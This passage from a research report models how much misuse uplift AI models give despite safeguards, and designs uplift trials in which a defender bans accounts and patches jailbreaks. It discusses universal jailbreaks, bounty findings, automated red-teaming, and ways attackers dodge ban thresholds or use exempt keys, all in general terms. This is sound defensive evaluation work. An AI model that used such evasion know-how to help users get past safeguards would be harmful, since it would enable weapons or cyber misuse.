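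Using the average time lost can also understate risk. Suppose half of attackers lose no time to safeguards and the other half lose two days for each useful day. The average loss is one day, but the two groups' chances of success are 5% and 1.67%, which average to 3.3%. The uplift is then about 23 units, instead of the 15 calculated from the average loss. The company should therefore put the full range of testers' curves into the formula, as Clymer and colleagues do by treating E(r) as a random quantity.

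### When a universal jailbreak suddenly appears

Clymer and colleagues also simulated the release of a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once. Simulated attackers start their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day the protected model begins to behave like the unprotected one. Attackers partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster rate that the unprotected model allows.

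In the worked example, an attacker on day 60 has had 30 useful days and a 1.5% chance of success. If the jailbreak appears that day and keeps working, the remaining 40 days are all useful. The attacker ends with 70 useful days and a 3.5% chance, compared with 2.5% if the safeguards had held.

Risk rises gradually after a jailbreak appears, because the first attackers to finish have had little time to use it. In the paper's simulation, risk took three months to cross the level the company had decided was acceptable. The company had promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by repairing the safeguards or, if that failed, by restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues conclude that one month is fast enough in this case.

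The three-month figure comes from illustrative inputs, and the one-month figure is an arbitrary assumption. With the inputs from the worked example, uplift would start at 15 units and rise by a quarter of a unit a day. It would cross a limit of 30 after 60 days, but a limit of 20 after 20 days, which is too soon for a company that takes a month to respond.

The company also has to notice the jailbreak. If the month starts only then, a jailbreak that stays private for more than two months would use up the whole margin in the paper's simulation.

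A patch doesn't undo the help attackers have already received. In the worked example, a jailbreak that works for 30 days raises uplift to 22.5 units. Uplift stays at that level for another 70 days because the attackers who finish then all had the full 30 days of easy access. It takes another 30 days to return to 15. A company that patches only when risk reaches its limit will therefore probably exceed that limit for some time.

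The simulation also leaves out any effect of the jailbreak on the number of attempts. If news of the jailbreak attracted people who would not otherwise have tried, risk could rise faster than simulated.

### Testing after release

A risk estimate made before release goes out of date as more people look for jailbreaks. The hypothetical company therefore keeps its red team working as long as the model is available, and recalculates the risk as the testers' curves change. It also pays for jailbreaks through a bug bounty and buys them on black markets when a novice could afford them.

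Real companies do some of this. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. Anthropic also watches for jailbreaks that sell for more than it pays, since a finder might then prefer to sell to an attacker.

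A bounty mostly reveals successful attempts. If one person reports a jailbreak after 50 hours, the company doesn't know whether 10 or 1,000 others spent 50 hours and found nothing. To estimate evasion time, the company would have to ask all participants to record their hours, or infer those hours from account activity.

Software can now do much of the searching for jailbreaks. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the people in its biological-weapons bounties. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

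This should let a company update part of its estimate within days of changing a classifier. It also makes human hours a less reliable measure of evasion time, because an attacker with similar software could leave it running for two days and spend almost none of their own time on the search. They might still lose many accounts, since an automated search can need a very large number of requests. A red team that works only by hand would miss both effects, so some testers should use the best automated tools that attackers could get.

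### Shared jailbreaks and the number of attackers

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions behind their formulas are false. Their general reply is that a company can make all of these assumptions conservative, so that any error should overstate the risk.

They assume, for example, that attempts are independent, although many attackers may rely on the same public jailbreak. Sharing a jailbreak doesn't by itself make the formula wrong, because the expected number of successes is the sum of each attempt's chance of success, even when attempts succeed or fail together. But it can concentrate the risk in a few bad years. Suppose uplift is 6.7 units in three years out of four and 40 in the fourth, when a universal jailbreak is available all year. The average is 15. A company with a limit of 20 would seem safe judging by the average, but uplift would be twice the limit in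 the fourth year.

The formula gives the wrong answer if testers work alone and attackers share jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues try to prevent this by letting testers search forums and buy jailbreaks, so that a public jailbreak shortens the testers' evasion time as well as the attackers'. This works less well for jailbreaks that a small group keeps to itself.

The formula also uses the same number of attempts whether or not the model is available. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) allowed for AI to change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They estimated that, across nine kinds of cyberattack, all four contributed to the rise in risk and none accounted for most of it.

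Suppose the availability of AI doubles the number of attempts in the worked example, from 10 to 20. With one day of evasion per useful day, the risk with the model is 50 units, the risk without it is still 10, and the uplift is 40. This equals the uplift from the unprotected model with 10 attempts.

To make the estimate conservative, it is better to use a larger number of attempts for R(post) than for R(none). Using 20 attempts for both also doubles the risk without AI, which the company subtracts, so the uplift comes to only 30.

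Conservative inputs also multiply, so doubling both the number of attempts and the damage raises every estimate of uplift fourfold. Clymer and colleagues warn that a company could end up "crying wolf" and restricting a model that poses little risk.

### Harm that needs little access

The method depends most on the assumption that attackers need access for a long time. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody causes large-scale harm with less than two weeks' work, and that an attacker gains nothing from getting more than a few answers a day.

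An attacker who gets past the safeguards on the first day might instead ask for a complete plan and save it. Suppose that plan is worth 60 useful days of help. The attacker's chance of success is then at least 3% and the uplift at least 20 units, even if the company patches the jailbreak the next morning and nobody finds another.

In a bioweapons planning trial described in Anthropic's February report, participants had two days to write a plan. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. So two days of access can improve a plan a great deal. But every participant made critical errors, and the trial did not test whether anyone could carry out a plan or correct it later without AI.

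Anthropic says it is unsure how much a single session could help. It expects attackers with months to work to benefit far more from continued assistance, and says many jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse. Both points suggest that a saved plan would help much less than 60 useful days, but neither effect has been measured over a complete project.

The assumption is wrong for cyberattacks that take hours, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work. Their method could still measure how long attackers need to get past the safeguards in place on the day of the attack, but a company should not count on later patches to reduce the risk.

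Cybercrime also takes too many forms for one list of requests to cover. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing forms of malware that are especially easy to make or close to ordinary programming. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with harder or more obviously criminal work. The company would need evidence for this inference, since a classifier might recognise some kinds of malware better than others.

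### Related estimates in 2026

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one of several possible paths. Anthropic's February risk report probably comes closest to a real application, but its argument is qualitative and it does not calculate a yearly risk. Anthropic reasons that non-experts would need access for a long time and that highly effective public jailbreaks are rare. It concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known biological and chemical weapons is "very low but not negligible".

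According to the report, Anthropic knew of no highly effective universal jailbreak that had been public in the previous six months or more, which suggests that attackers seldom get easy access. But jailbreaks found privately took longer to fix than the company had hoped. A calculation like the one above would let readers see how slow repairs would have to become before the risk was no longer very low.

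Some attackers could avoid the safeguards that the red team tests. Anthropic exempts certain trusted users from its blocking classifiers, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. It vets these customers and looks for leaked keys, but someone who stole an exempt user's key would need almost no time to evade the safeguards. Attackers would also need almost no time if a company's safeguards were off by mistake. The Next Web reported that this happened on contractor platforms, where Anthropic's classifiers did not run for eleven months. Clymer and colleagues argue that safeguards will stay in place because the company has committed to procedures for testing and repairing them, and because no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Neither reason rules out a mistake by the company. A company should calculate the risk from these routes separately and add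 it to the total.

Attackers can also switch to another company's model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models. R(none) is the risk with no AI model at all, so it is the wrong baseline for estimating how much risk one more model adds when others are already available. If attackers in the worked example could get a 3% chance of success by using a rival's model, a safeguarded model that gave them a 2.5% chance would add no risk.

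*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler calculation. It also multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm, but it uses a single multiplier to account for how a company releases its model. The multiplier is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a programming interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be above 1 for released weights. A single multiplier makes companies easier to compare, but two companies that offer the same kind of access would get the same multiplier unless someone adjusts it, even if one patches in 3 days and the other in 15. Anterola and colleagues chose their multipliers for illustration and want to replace them with audited measurements of safeguards, which evasion-time curves could supply.

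*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI in general, and calls for assessment throughout a system's life. The hypothetical company's continuous testing partly does this, but it covers only misuse and will continue only as long as the company funds it.

The inputs are a bigger weakness than the formulas. In the last row of the worked example, the uplift is 6.7 units. Doubling the chance of success per useful day with the unprotected model, from 0.05% to 0.1%, raises the uplift to 23.3 units, three and a half times as much. Small errors in the inputs can change the uplift a lot because it is the difference between two similar numbers, 16.7 and 10.

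Testers can measure evasion time fairly directly, but nobody can count successes in a real attempt to start an epidemic. When Anterola and colleagues applied their calculation to biological risk, they found the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold. Cybercrime offers more data, but estimates are still uncertain. Murray and colleagues asked nine experts to estimate the effect of AI on one kind of attack, and the answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. Uplift trials can improve the estimates of success with and without AI, at least for safe stand-in tasks. Estimates of the number of attackers and the damage they would do have to come from other evidence.

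## Designing an uplift trial in which the safeguards respond

Recent uplift trials have left out the bans and patches that an attacker would face. To include them, researchers have to write down how the defender will act and give participants a reason to keep trying after the defender stops them.

### What recent trials tested

The Boston laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% with AI and 19% without. AI seemed to help more with individual tasks. For example, 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is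 therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices in a laboratory, but not against a moderate one.

AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on questions and coding tasks from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several companies' models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The models had their usual safeguards, and according to the paper's summary, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. That figure is weak evidence that the safeguards were easy to get past, because it counts everyone who gave no indication of difficulty, which could include people who never met a refusal or didn't mention one.

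A much larger trial at Amazon tested planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a pre-release model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard.

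Amazon trained the model on examples of the problem and updated its content filter only after the participants had finished. A repeat of the test no longer found material uplift.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a smaller trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted errors that would make the whole procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the safeguards from Mythos Preview to see what the model could do at worst. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an earlier trial, with groups of 8 to 10 people, in which Anthropic also removed the safeguards.

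| Trial | People | Time | Safeguards | Model version | Bans or patches during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston laboratory work | 153 novices | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks | Classifiers off | New models added twice | None described |
| Biology questions and coding | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours per task | On | One model added midway | None described |
| Weapons planning | 527 non-experts | 1 or 2 days | Main text does not specify | One pre-release model | None described |
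| Virus protocol | 28 biologists | 16 hours over 3 days | Removed from Mythos Preview | One fixed version | None described |

None of the four describes a responsive defender, but some researchers have had to deal with changing safeguards. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials, and one had noticed the same model refusing many more requests after an update. Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison between arms can still be fair if such a change reaches every participant at once. The trial then measures the effect of access to a changing system over a certain period. A trial with a responsive defender would measure the same thing, except that the researchers would plan the changes.

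### Four arms

To separate the model's effect from the defender's, a trial needs four arms. All participants attempt the same task with internet access. One arm has no AI, one has the model without safeguards, one has the model with fixed safeguards, and one has the same model and starting safeguards, plus a defender who responds during the trial. Suppose the success rates are 8%, 20%, 16% and 11%, respectively.

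| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model against no AI | 12 points | Help the model gives when nothing stops the user |
| Unprotected model against fixed safeguards | 4 points | Help that the starting safeguards prevent |
| Fixed safeguards against responsive defender | 5 points | Further help that monitoring, bans and patches prevent |
| Responsive defender against no AI | 3 points | Uplift that remains in the service as the company runs it |

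A test of the model with its safeguards frozen would have measured an uplift of 8 percentage points (16% minus 8%), nearly three times the 3 points that remain when the defender responds.

These comparisons work only if the three AI arms use the same underlying model. A company can arrange this because its classifiers are separate from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Mythos 5.1 would be convenient for the unprotected arm, but researchers would have to remove whatever safeguards it still has.

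Outside researchers could instead build their own defender around a commercial model, but they might attribute the effects of the provider's safeguards to their defender. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found this problem in an automated test with no human participants. Two combinations of a model and an added filter blocked risky biology questions more often than harmless ones, but the provider's own refusals already produced a gap of 55 percentage points, and the added filters changed it by −4 and 0 points. Mahato also had to abandon a planned repeat of the test because the chosen model became unavailable. A trial lasting weeks therefore needs the provider to guarantee access to one model and to record which safeguard blocked each request.

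Participants should be able to share what they learn, but only with people under the same conditions. Researchers could divide every arm into groups of ten, each with a private forum. Each group with a responsive defender would have its own copy of the classifier, so a jailbreak found by one group would lead to a patch for that group alone. The groups without AI need forums too, or the trial would measure the benefit of having colleagues as well as the benefit of AI.

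Researchers also have to decide what to tell participants about bans. If people in the responsive arm know they can lose their accounts, some will work more slowly or disguise their requests. Real attackers do this too, so it makes sense to tell each arm the truth about its own rules. The 5-point difference in the example would then include the effect of caution as well as that of the bans and patches.

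### A sample response policy

The thresholds and deadlines in this response policy are only an example.

| Event | Defender's action | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks a request, or a nightly check finds a dangerous answer | Record a flag on the account | Immediately |
| An account gets three flags in seven days | A reviewer reads its history | 12 hours after the third flag |
| The reviewer confirms a deliberate attempt to get forbidden help | Ban the account | 24 hours after the third flag |
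| Another account shares payment details or near-identical prompts with a banned one | A reviewer reads that account's history | 24 hours after the ban |
| A reviewer finds a working jailbreak | Release a patch | 72 hours after the discovery |
| The jailbreak is universal | Make the classifier block more until the patch is ready | 4 hours after the discovery |
| A banned participant appeals | A second reviewer decides | 48 hours after the appeal |

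Suppose a participant first uses a jailbreak at 10 a.m. on Saturday and gets a third flag at 10 a.m. on Monday. A reviewer finds the jailbreak at 10 p.m. that day. The participant loses the account on Tuesday morning, but the jailbreak isn't patched until 10 p.m. on Thursday, so the exposure time is five and a half days. Other members of the group can use the jailbreak until the patch, unless it is universal and the stricter classifier stops it first.

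The defender should act at the stated time, even if staff finish early. If engineers released a patch for one group after 20 hours and for another after the full 72, the two groups would have faced different defenses. When staff miss a deadline, they should release the patch as soon as it is ready and record the delay.

The policy also needs a limit on false alarms, because a defender could stop every attack by blocking nearly everything. For example, it might forbid any patch that blocks more than 1% of a fixed set of harmless requests. In Mahato's test, the two filters chosen for testing on new questions still stopped risky ones more often than harmless ones. But both failed the test's 20% limit on interference with harmless questions, with upper estimates of 52% and 41%.

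By the end of the trial, the groups may face different versions of the safeguards, so the result may not apply to any single version. One group might find a role-play jailbreak in the first week and another a translation trick in the fourth, so that by the eighth week each faces a different classifier. The groups share the model, the starting safeguards and the policy, so the trial estimates how much help attackers get from this model when a company runs it under that policy.

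That estimate can remain useful after the classifier changes again, provided that the company keeps to the policy and the model's abilities stay about the same. The estimate would be misleading if the company took ten days to release a patch that arrived in 72 hours during the trial, so researchers should base the trial's deadlines on the company's records. If they can afford more groups, they could also test a slower policy.

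*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for trials of this general kind, based partly on transparency and repeatability. If the defender responds during the trial, it would be sensible to register its response policy before the trial starts and publish a log of every departure from it. Participants should not see the policy's exact thresholds until the trial ends.

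### Fixed rules or a free human team

A trial is easier to repeat if the defender follows rules, because another laboratory could run the same policy with different staff and compare results. But participants may work out the rules. Someone who realises that the third flag in a week leads to a review can stop after two each week, and a defender bound by the policy has to let this continue.

A human team free to use its own judgment could notice the pattern and investigate. It could also leave one account open to find the others in the group, or guess what an attacker will try next. This is closer to how a company's investigators work, but the result would depend on who was on the team, and it might be impossible to find an equally skilled investigator for a second trial.

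If every account in the trial belongs to a participant, either kind of defender has an unrealistic advantage, because every suspicion is correct. On the imaginary service with 10 million accounts, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belonged to attackers. If the detector flags 36 of a trial's 40 participants, the researchers would have to add about 4,000 innocent accounts that had also set off the detector to give reviewers the same mix. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take about 1,000 hours. Adding only 400 innocent accounts would reduce that to about 110 hours, but around 8% of the flagged accounts would be malicious, which would make the reviewers' job easier than in practice.

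For a first trial, the fixed policy is the better choice, with human judgement only where the policy calls for it, such as deciding whether an attempt was deliberate. Two reviewers could separately judge the same sample of accounts to show how much those decisions depend on who makes them. A few additional groups could face a team free to choose its own responses. If far fewer people succeeded against that team, the fixed-policy result would probably overstate the risk from a company with good investigators.

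### Recruiting and paying the attackers

Participants should resemble the attackers of concern in their knowledge of the subject, but they also need to know how to use AI. In the Boston trial, participants had four hours of training with AI, and 40% of those in the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete newcomer to AI to gain little at first and perhaps succeed after six months of learning. Researchers could recruit people who already use AI often, or give everyone a few weeks of practice before assigning them to arms.

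Pay should give people a reason to continue after a refusal or a ban. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people on their written tasks by the hour, with no reward for good answers. A large prize for final success may not motivate people much either if few expect to win it. A $5,000 prize is worth $500 on average to someone with a 10% chance of winning, or about $3 an hour over the 156 hours of the Boston trial. Smaller payments for each completed step would reward more people. Counting the steps would also give researchers more information, since the AI arm in Boston was ahead on 21 of 22 steps even though it did no better overall.

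Rewards for success also tempt people in the arm without AI to cheat by using it. Zhang and colleagues thought cheating unlikely partly because their participants had nothing to gain from it. In the Boston trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm admitted to occasionally using AI. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest using restricted laptops, putting each arm in a separate room, and letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty.

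The trial should last at least eight weeks, because many two-week trials could end before there was anything to patch.

Banned participants need a way to regain access that takes about as much time and money as it would take a real attacker. For example, researchers could give each participant $600 and let them keep whatever they don't spend. After a ban, participants could wait a week for a new trial account or pay $200 to get one the next day. The right price and delay depend on the attacker, and researchers could estimate both by testing how quickly people can get past a company's identity checks. A separate set of trial groups could get nearly free accounts, to represent organised attackers who have them in bulk.

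Real attackers can also turn to another company's model. If only the people in the AI arms could do this, the comparison with no AI would include the other model's help. One solution is to give all three AI arms the same older open-weight model and add a fifth arm that gets only that model. If 10% of the fifth arm succeeded, and 11% succeeded with the new service and a responsive defender, the service would add only 1 point to what attackers could already do, although its uplift over no AI is 3 points.

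### Letting experts supply the jailbreaks

Novices in an eight-week trial may never find a universal jailbreak, but novices outside the trial could use one that somebody else had found. To account for this, a separate team of experts can search for jailbreaks without attempting the main task. The researchers then post any the team finds to the novices' forums, as a template with instructions.

The researchers also need a rule for when to release jailbreaks to the novices. They might post each jailbreak two days after an expert finds it, to represent the time it takes to spread. Holding some back would represent jailbreaks that their finders keep secret. If the novices get a new universal jailbreak every week, the trial simulates a much worse situation than Anthropic expected for public jailbreaks. That may be acceptable as a worst case, but the researchers should report how many jailbreaks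 they released and how long each one worked.

The arms with fixed and responsive safeguards should have separate expert teams with similar skills and equal hours. If one team worked in both arms, it could develop an idea against the fixed safeguards, where nothing gets patched, and then use it against the responsive ones. The team facing the responsive safeguards has to attack each group's current classifier, since a jailbreak that works against one group's copy may already fail against another's. With many groups, this would take too much of the experts' time, so they might attack only a few copies and have software test each jailbreak on the rest.

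Bans on the experts can take the form of a time penalty, as in the red-team evaluation that Clymer and colleagues propose.

### Harmless tasks

Participants in the Boston trial worked with a gene-therapy virus, which let them practise many of the necessary skills without making anything dangerous. The classifiers were off, so the choice of virus did not affect what the models would answer. In a trial with the classifiers on, a harmless task would be a poor test of them, because a good classifier should let participants ask about it.

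The trial's classifier therefore has to block requests about the substitute about as well as requests about the real subject. Researchers could check this by trying 1,000 known jailbreaks on each. If 20 got dangerous answers about the real subject and 60 got answers about the substitute, the trial would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The model's own refusals are harder to reproduce, because the company trained it to refuse help with weapons but not with gene therapy. Retraining the model to refuse the substitute would solve this, but the AI arms would no longer use exactly the same model.

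The plans in the Amazon trial concerned real weapons, so they did not have this problem. But nobody could carry them out, so the experts could only estimate whether each plan would work. The researchers also had to keep hundreds of attack plans secure. For cyberattacks, participants can safely attempt the whole task on a simulated company network. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said the difficulty is making the network realistic enough for the result to matter.

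### Consent and secrecy

Participants have to agree in advance that they may lose access to the AI system. The consent form can say this without revealing what triggers a ban. Hourly pay should continue during a ban, so that people lose only time, part of their fund and some of their chance of a bonus. The company must also keep trial bans separate from its real enforcement, or someone could lose a personal account for doing what the researchers asked.

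The form should say who will read the conversations, and that the researchers will report anyone who seems to intend real harm. People may find it distressing to play an attacker. In three of the four subject areas at Amazon, participants played a man who had an extremist hatred of women and was planning mass murder. A trial like that should let people leave with the pay they have earned, as the Boston trial did.

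A jailbreak found in the trial might also work on the public service. The trial should therefore run on a separate copy of the system, and the researchers should tell the company about serious jailbreaks immediately. The company can then protect its customers while the groups with fixed safeguards keep the old classifier and the groups with responsive safeguards get their patch after 72 hours. The engineers who make the public patch should not work on the trial's defences, because they would already have worked on a fix.

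If the same jailbreak works on other companies' models, the researchers should tell those companies too. Participants can agree to keep the methods secret for a set period and use them only on the trial's laptops, but the agreement shouldn't prevent the researchers from warning another company. Before publishing, Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks and approve publication. A similar board could decide how much to reveal about the jailbreaks.

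### Cost

The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a four-person team more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A trial with four arms of the same size would need about 306 participants, who would cost $3.8 million at the same average. Participant costs should actually be lower than this, because METR says that most of the costs are fixed. The trial would also need defenders and experts, and nine of them working full-time for eight weeks at $100 an hour would add about $290,000. Using written or computer tasks would save the cost of a laboratory.

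METR considers a lack of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than a lack of money, and a trial with a responsive defender would need more skilled staff. It would also need a company willing to share its classifiers, its records and a version of its model without safeguards.

Trials are also slow compared with model releases. Four new frontier models came out while the Boston trial was running, and companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each model. It also mentions a continuous trial in which new participants join as new models appear. That design would suit a trial in which the company responds to misuse, because each new group would face safeguards that the company had already been repairing for months.

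Researchers could also save money by running the arms in stages, starting with the unprotected model and no AI. If people with the unprotected model do hardly better than people with no AI, the defender has little to prevent, and the other two arms may be unnecessary. If the difference is large, the researchers can recruit for the remaining arms, but they would also need to add some new people to the first two, in case recruits or outside tools have changed.

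### Replaying attacks and simulating attackers

The cheapest alternative is to record attacks and replay them against later defences. Researchers could also apply several response policies to the same records. Suppose a participant facing fixed safeguards got 10 useful answers a day for 20 days, and would have received a third flag at the end of day 6. A ban 24 hours after that flag would have cut the total from 200 answers to 70, and a ban seven days after it would have cut the total to 130. Software could repeat this calculation for every participant and dozens of policies in an afternoon.

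A replay leaves out everything the attacker would have done differently. The participant might have opened a new account on day 8, or given up. If a patch had blocked a recorded jailbreak, the attacker might have found a variant an hour later. Replays will therefore usually make bans and patches look more effective than they are. Long conversations are especially hard to replay, because once the model gives a different answer, the participant's recorded reply may no longer make sense. Replays are still useful for rejecting bad policies, since a patch that fails against old attacks is unlikely to stop new ones.

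Researchers could simulate attackers with AI agents that search for jailbreaks, lose accounts, pay for new ones and share what they learn. They could run thousands of these simulations under different policies. But they would have to choose how readily the agents give up, which is something a trial with people would measure. The simulations also can't show how well a person would use the answers in a laboratory.

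Even on written tasks, it is hard to know whether agents will do better or worse than the people they stand in for. In Anthropic's virus-protocol trial, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors as an agent, close to the 4.3 averaged by biologists using it. But Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat novices with access to models. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a general test, novices with AI did better, scoring 28% against the model's 21%. A simulation could therefore overstate uplift on some tasks and understate it on others.

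Companies could also learn from real users. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using staggered releases as experiments. For example, a company could introduce a faster ban policy for a random half of its accounts and compare how many banned users return in each half. This would cost little and involve real attackers, though the company would see only what they did on its own service, not whether they succeeded elsewhere. Such an experiment would be reasonable for spam or minor fraud, but no company should deliberately respond more slowly to half of the people seeking help with a biological weapon.

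Replays and simulations would be most useful before a full trial, to choose one or two policies to test on people. A small pilot could then show whether reviewers can meet the deadlines and whether participants understand how to return after a ban. The laboratory pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was too small for statistically significant results, but the researchers concluded that watching people work with AI is valuable in itself. In a pilot with a responsive defender, researchers could watch what people do in the first hour after a ban, which replays and simulations can't show.

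## Analysing a trial in which users are banned and safeguards change

After the trial, researchers have to estimate uplift from their records of bans, patches and successes. The most tempting mistake is to exclude banned participants on the grounds that they could no longer use the AI.

### Keeping banned participants in the analysis

Suppose 100 people use a model with a responsive defender, who bans 40 of them. Of the other 60, 10 complete the task. Two of the banned participants also complete it, perhaps with new accounts or saved answers, so the success rate is 12%. Researchers who dropped the banned participants would get 10 out of 60, or 17%. If 8% of people succeed without AI, this mistake more than doubles the estimated uplift, from 4 percentage points to about 9.

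The right figure is 12% because the company wants to know how often people who set out to misuse its service succeed, and some of those people will get banned. Bans are part of the service the trial is testing.

Drug trials have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug or switch to another. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline, calls such a change an intercurrent event, meaning something that happens after treatment starts and affects what the outcome means or whether it exists. Under its "treatment policy" strategy, researchers use every participant's outcome even if the event occurred. This follows the intention-to-treat principle of analysing people in the group they were assigned to, whatever happened next. *The estimands framework*, a primer on the guideline, explains that the strategy suits events that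 would also occur in routine practice. Bans would also occur outside a trial, so the strategy suits them.

Dropping banned participants also makes the comparison between arms unfair. Nobody in the arm without AI gets banned, so researchers can't remove the people there whom the defender would have banned. If the defender mostly catches careless people, the 60 who remain will be more careful on average than the 100 without AI. Banned participants might also have done worse than the others even without the bans, so researchers can't attribute the 12-point gap between their success rates (5% and 17%) to the bans alone.

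ICH describes four other strategies, which answer different questions.

| Strategy | Question it answers about bans | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How many people succeed on a service that bans attackers? | 12% |
| Composite | How many succeed and also avoid a ban? | 10% |
| While on treatment | How many succeed before any ban? | 10–12%, depending on when the two banned participants finished |
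| Hypothetical | How many would succeed if the company banned nobody? | Unknown without further assumptions or an arm with patches but no bans |
| Principal stratum | How much does AI help people whom the defender would never ban? | Unknown, because nobody can identify these people in the arm without AI |

Researchers should choose a strategy before the trial and state it, but few do. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* found at least one intercurrent event in 242 trials, 95% of those it reviewed, but researchers had stated how they handled such events in only four trials.

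A ban does not by itself create missing data, because researchers can still find out whether a banned participant succeeds if that person stays in the trial. But if 10 of 100 participants leave after being banned, and the researchers count 12 successes among the other 90, the true success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 22%. This is a strong reason to keep paying people after a ban.

Researchers should also record when and why each person stopped using the model. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* counts people as having discontinued an online treatment programme if they stop logging in before they finish. In an uplift trial, someone may stop logging in because they were banned, gave up or preferred another company's model, and a company could respond differently to each of these.

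Some participants also break the rules of their arm, like the four people in the Boston trial's internet-only arm who admitted using AI. They stay in the main analysis too, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a second estimate of the effect on people who followed their assignment. If everyone in the AI arm uses the model, 10% of the other arm uses it too, and the arms differ by 4 points, the second estimate is 4 / 0.9, or about 4.4 points. This assumes that assignment affects success only through use of the model. Researchers shouldn't make this adjustment for banned participants, because they received the service they were assigned to.

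### When one participant affects the others

A standard analysis assumes that one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else's result. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that this assumption of "no interference" usually fails for infectious diseases. It also fails when participants share a service that the defender patches.

Suppose all 100 participants in one arm of a trial use the same classifier. One of them uses a universal jailbreak carelessly on day 3, and by day 6 the defender has patched it for everyone. If that person had been in another arm, the rest might have used the jailbreak for weeks. The result for the whole arm therefore depends partly on one chance event, and recruiting another 100 people to the same copy of the service would not average out its effect.

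Giving each group a separate copy of the service, as described earlier, solves this if researchers assign whole groups at random. People can then affect others in their own group but not people in other groups, which statisticians call partial interference. The defender's staff can accidentally break this separation, because an engineer who has seen a jailbreak in one group may recognise it sooner in another. Each group therefore needs its own staff, or staff who, when working on a group, may act only on its records.

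Researchers can also measure how much participants affect one another. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* describes a two-stage vaccine trial, based on work by Hudgens and Halloran, in which only some members of each group get vaccinated. In an uplift trial, the defender could patch jailbreaks in every group but ban people in only half of them. In the groups with bans, researchers could randomly exempt half of the accounts.

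Suppose 16% of people succeed in the groups without bans. In the groups with bans, 14% of the people exempt from bans and 10% of the others succeed. The direct effect of being subject to bans is then a reduction of 4 percentage points (from 14% to 10%). The exempt people also do 2 percentage points worse than people in groups without bans, perhaps because their banned colleagues share fewer jailbreaks. A trial where everyone worked alone could not measure this indirect effect.

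### Why the number of groups matters

People in the same group tend to get similar results, because they share jailbreaks and face the same patches. Each additional member therefore adds less information than an independent person would. To account for this, researchers divide the number of participants by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of people in each group and r is the correlation within groups. If r is 0, people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups. If it is 1, everyone in a group gets the same result.

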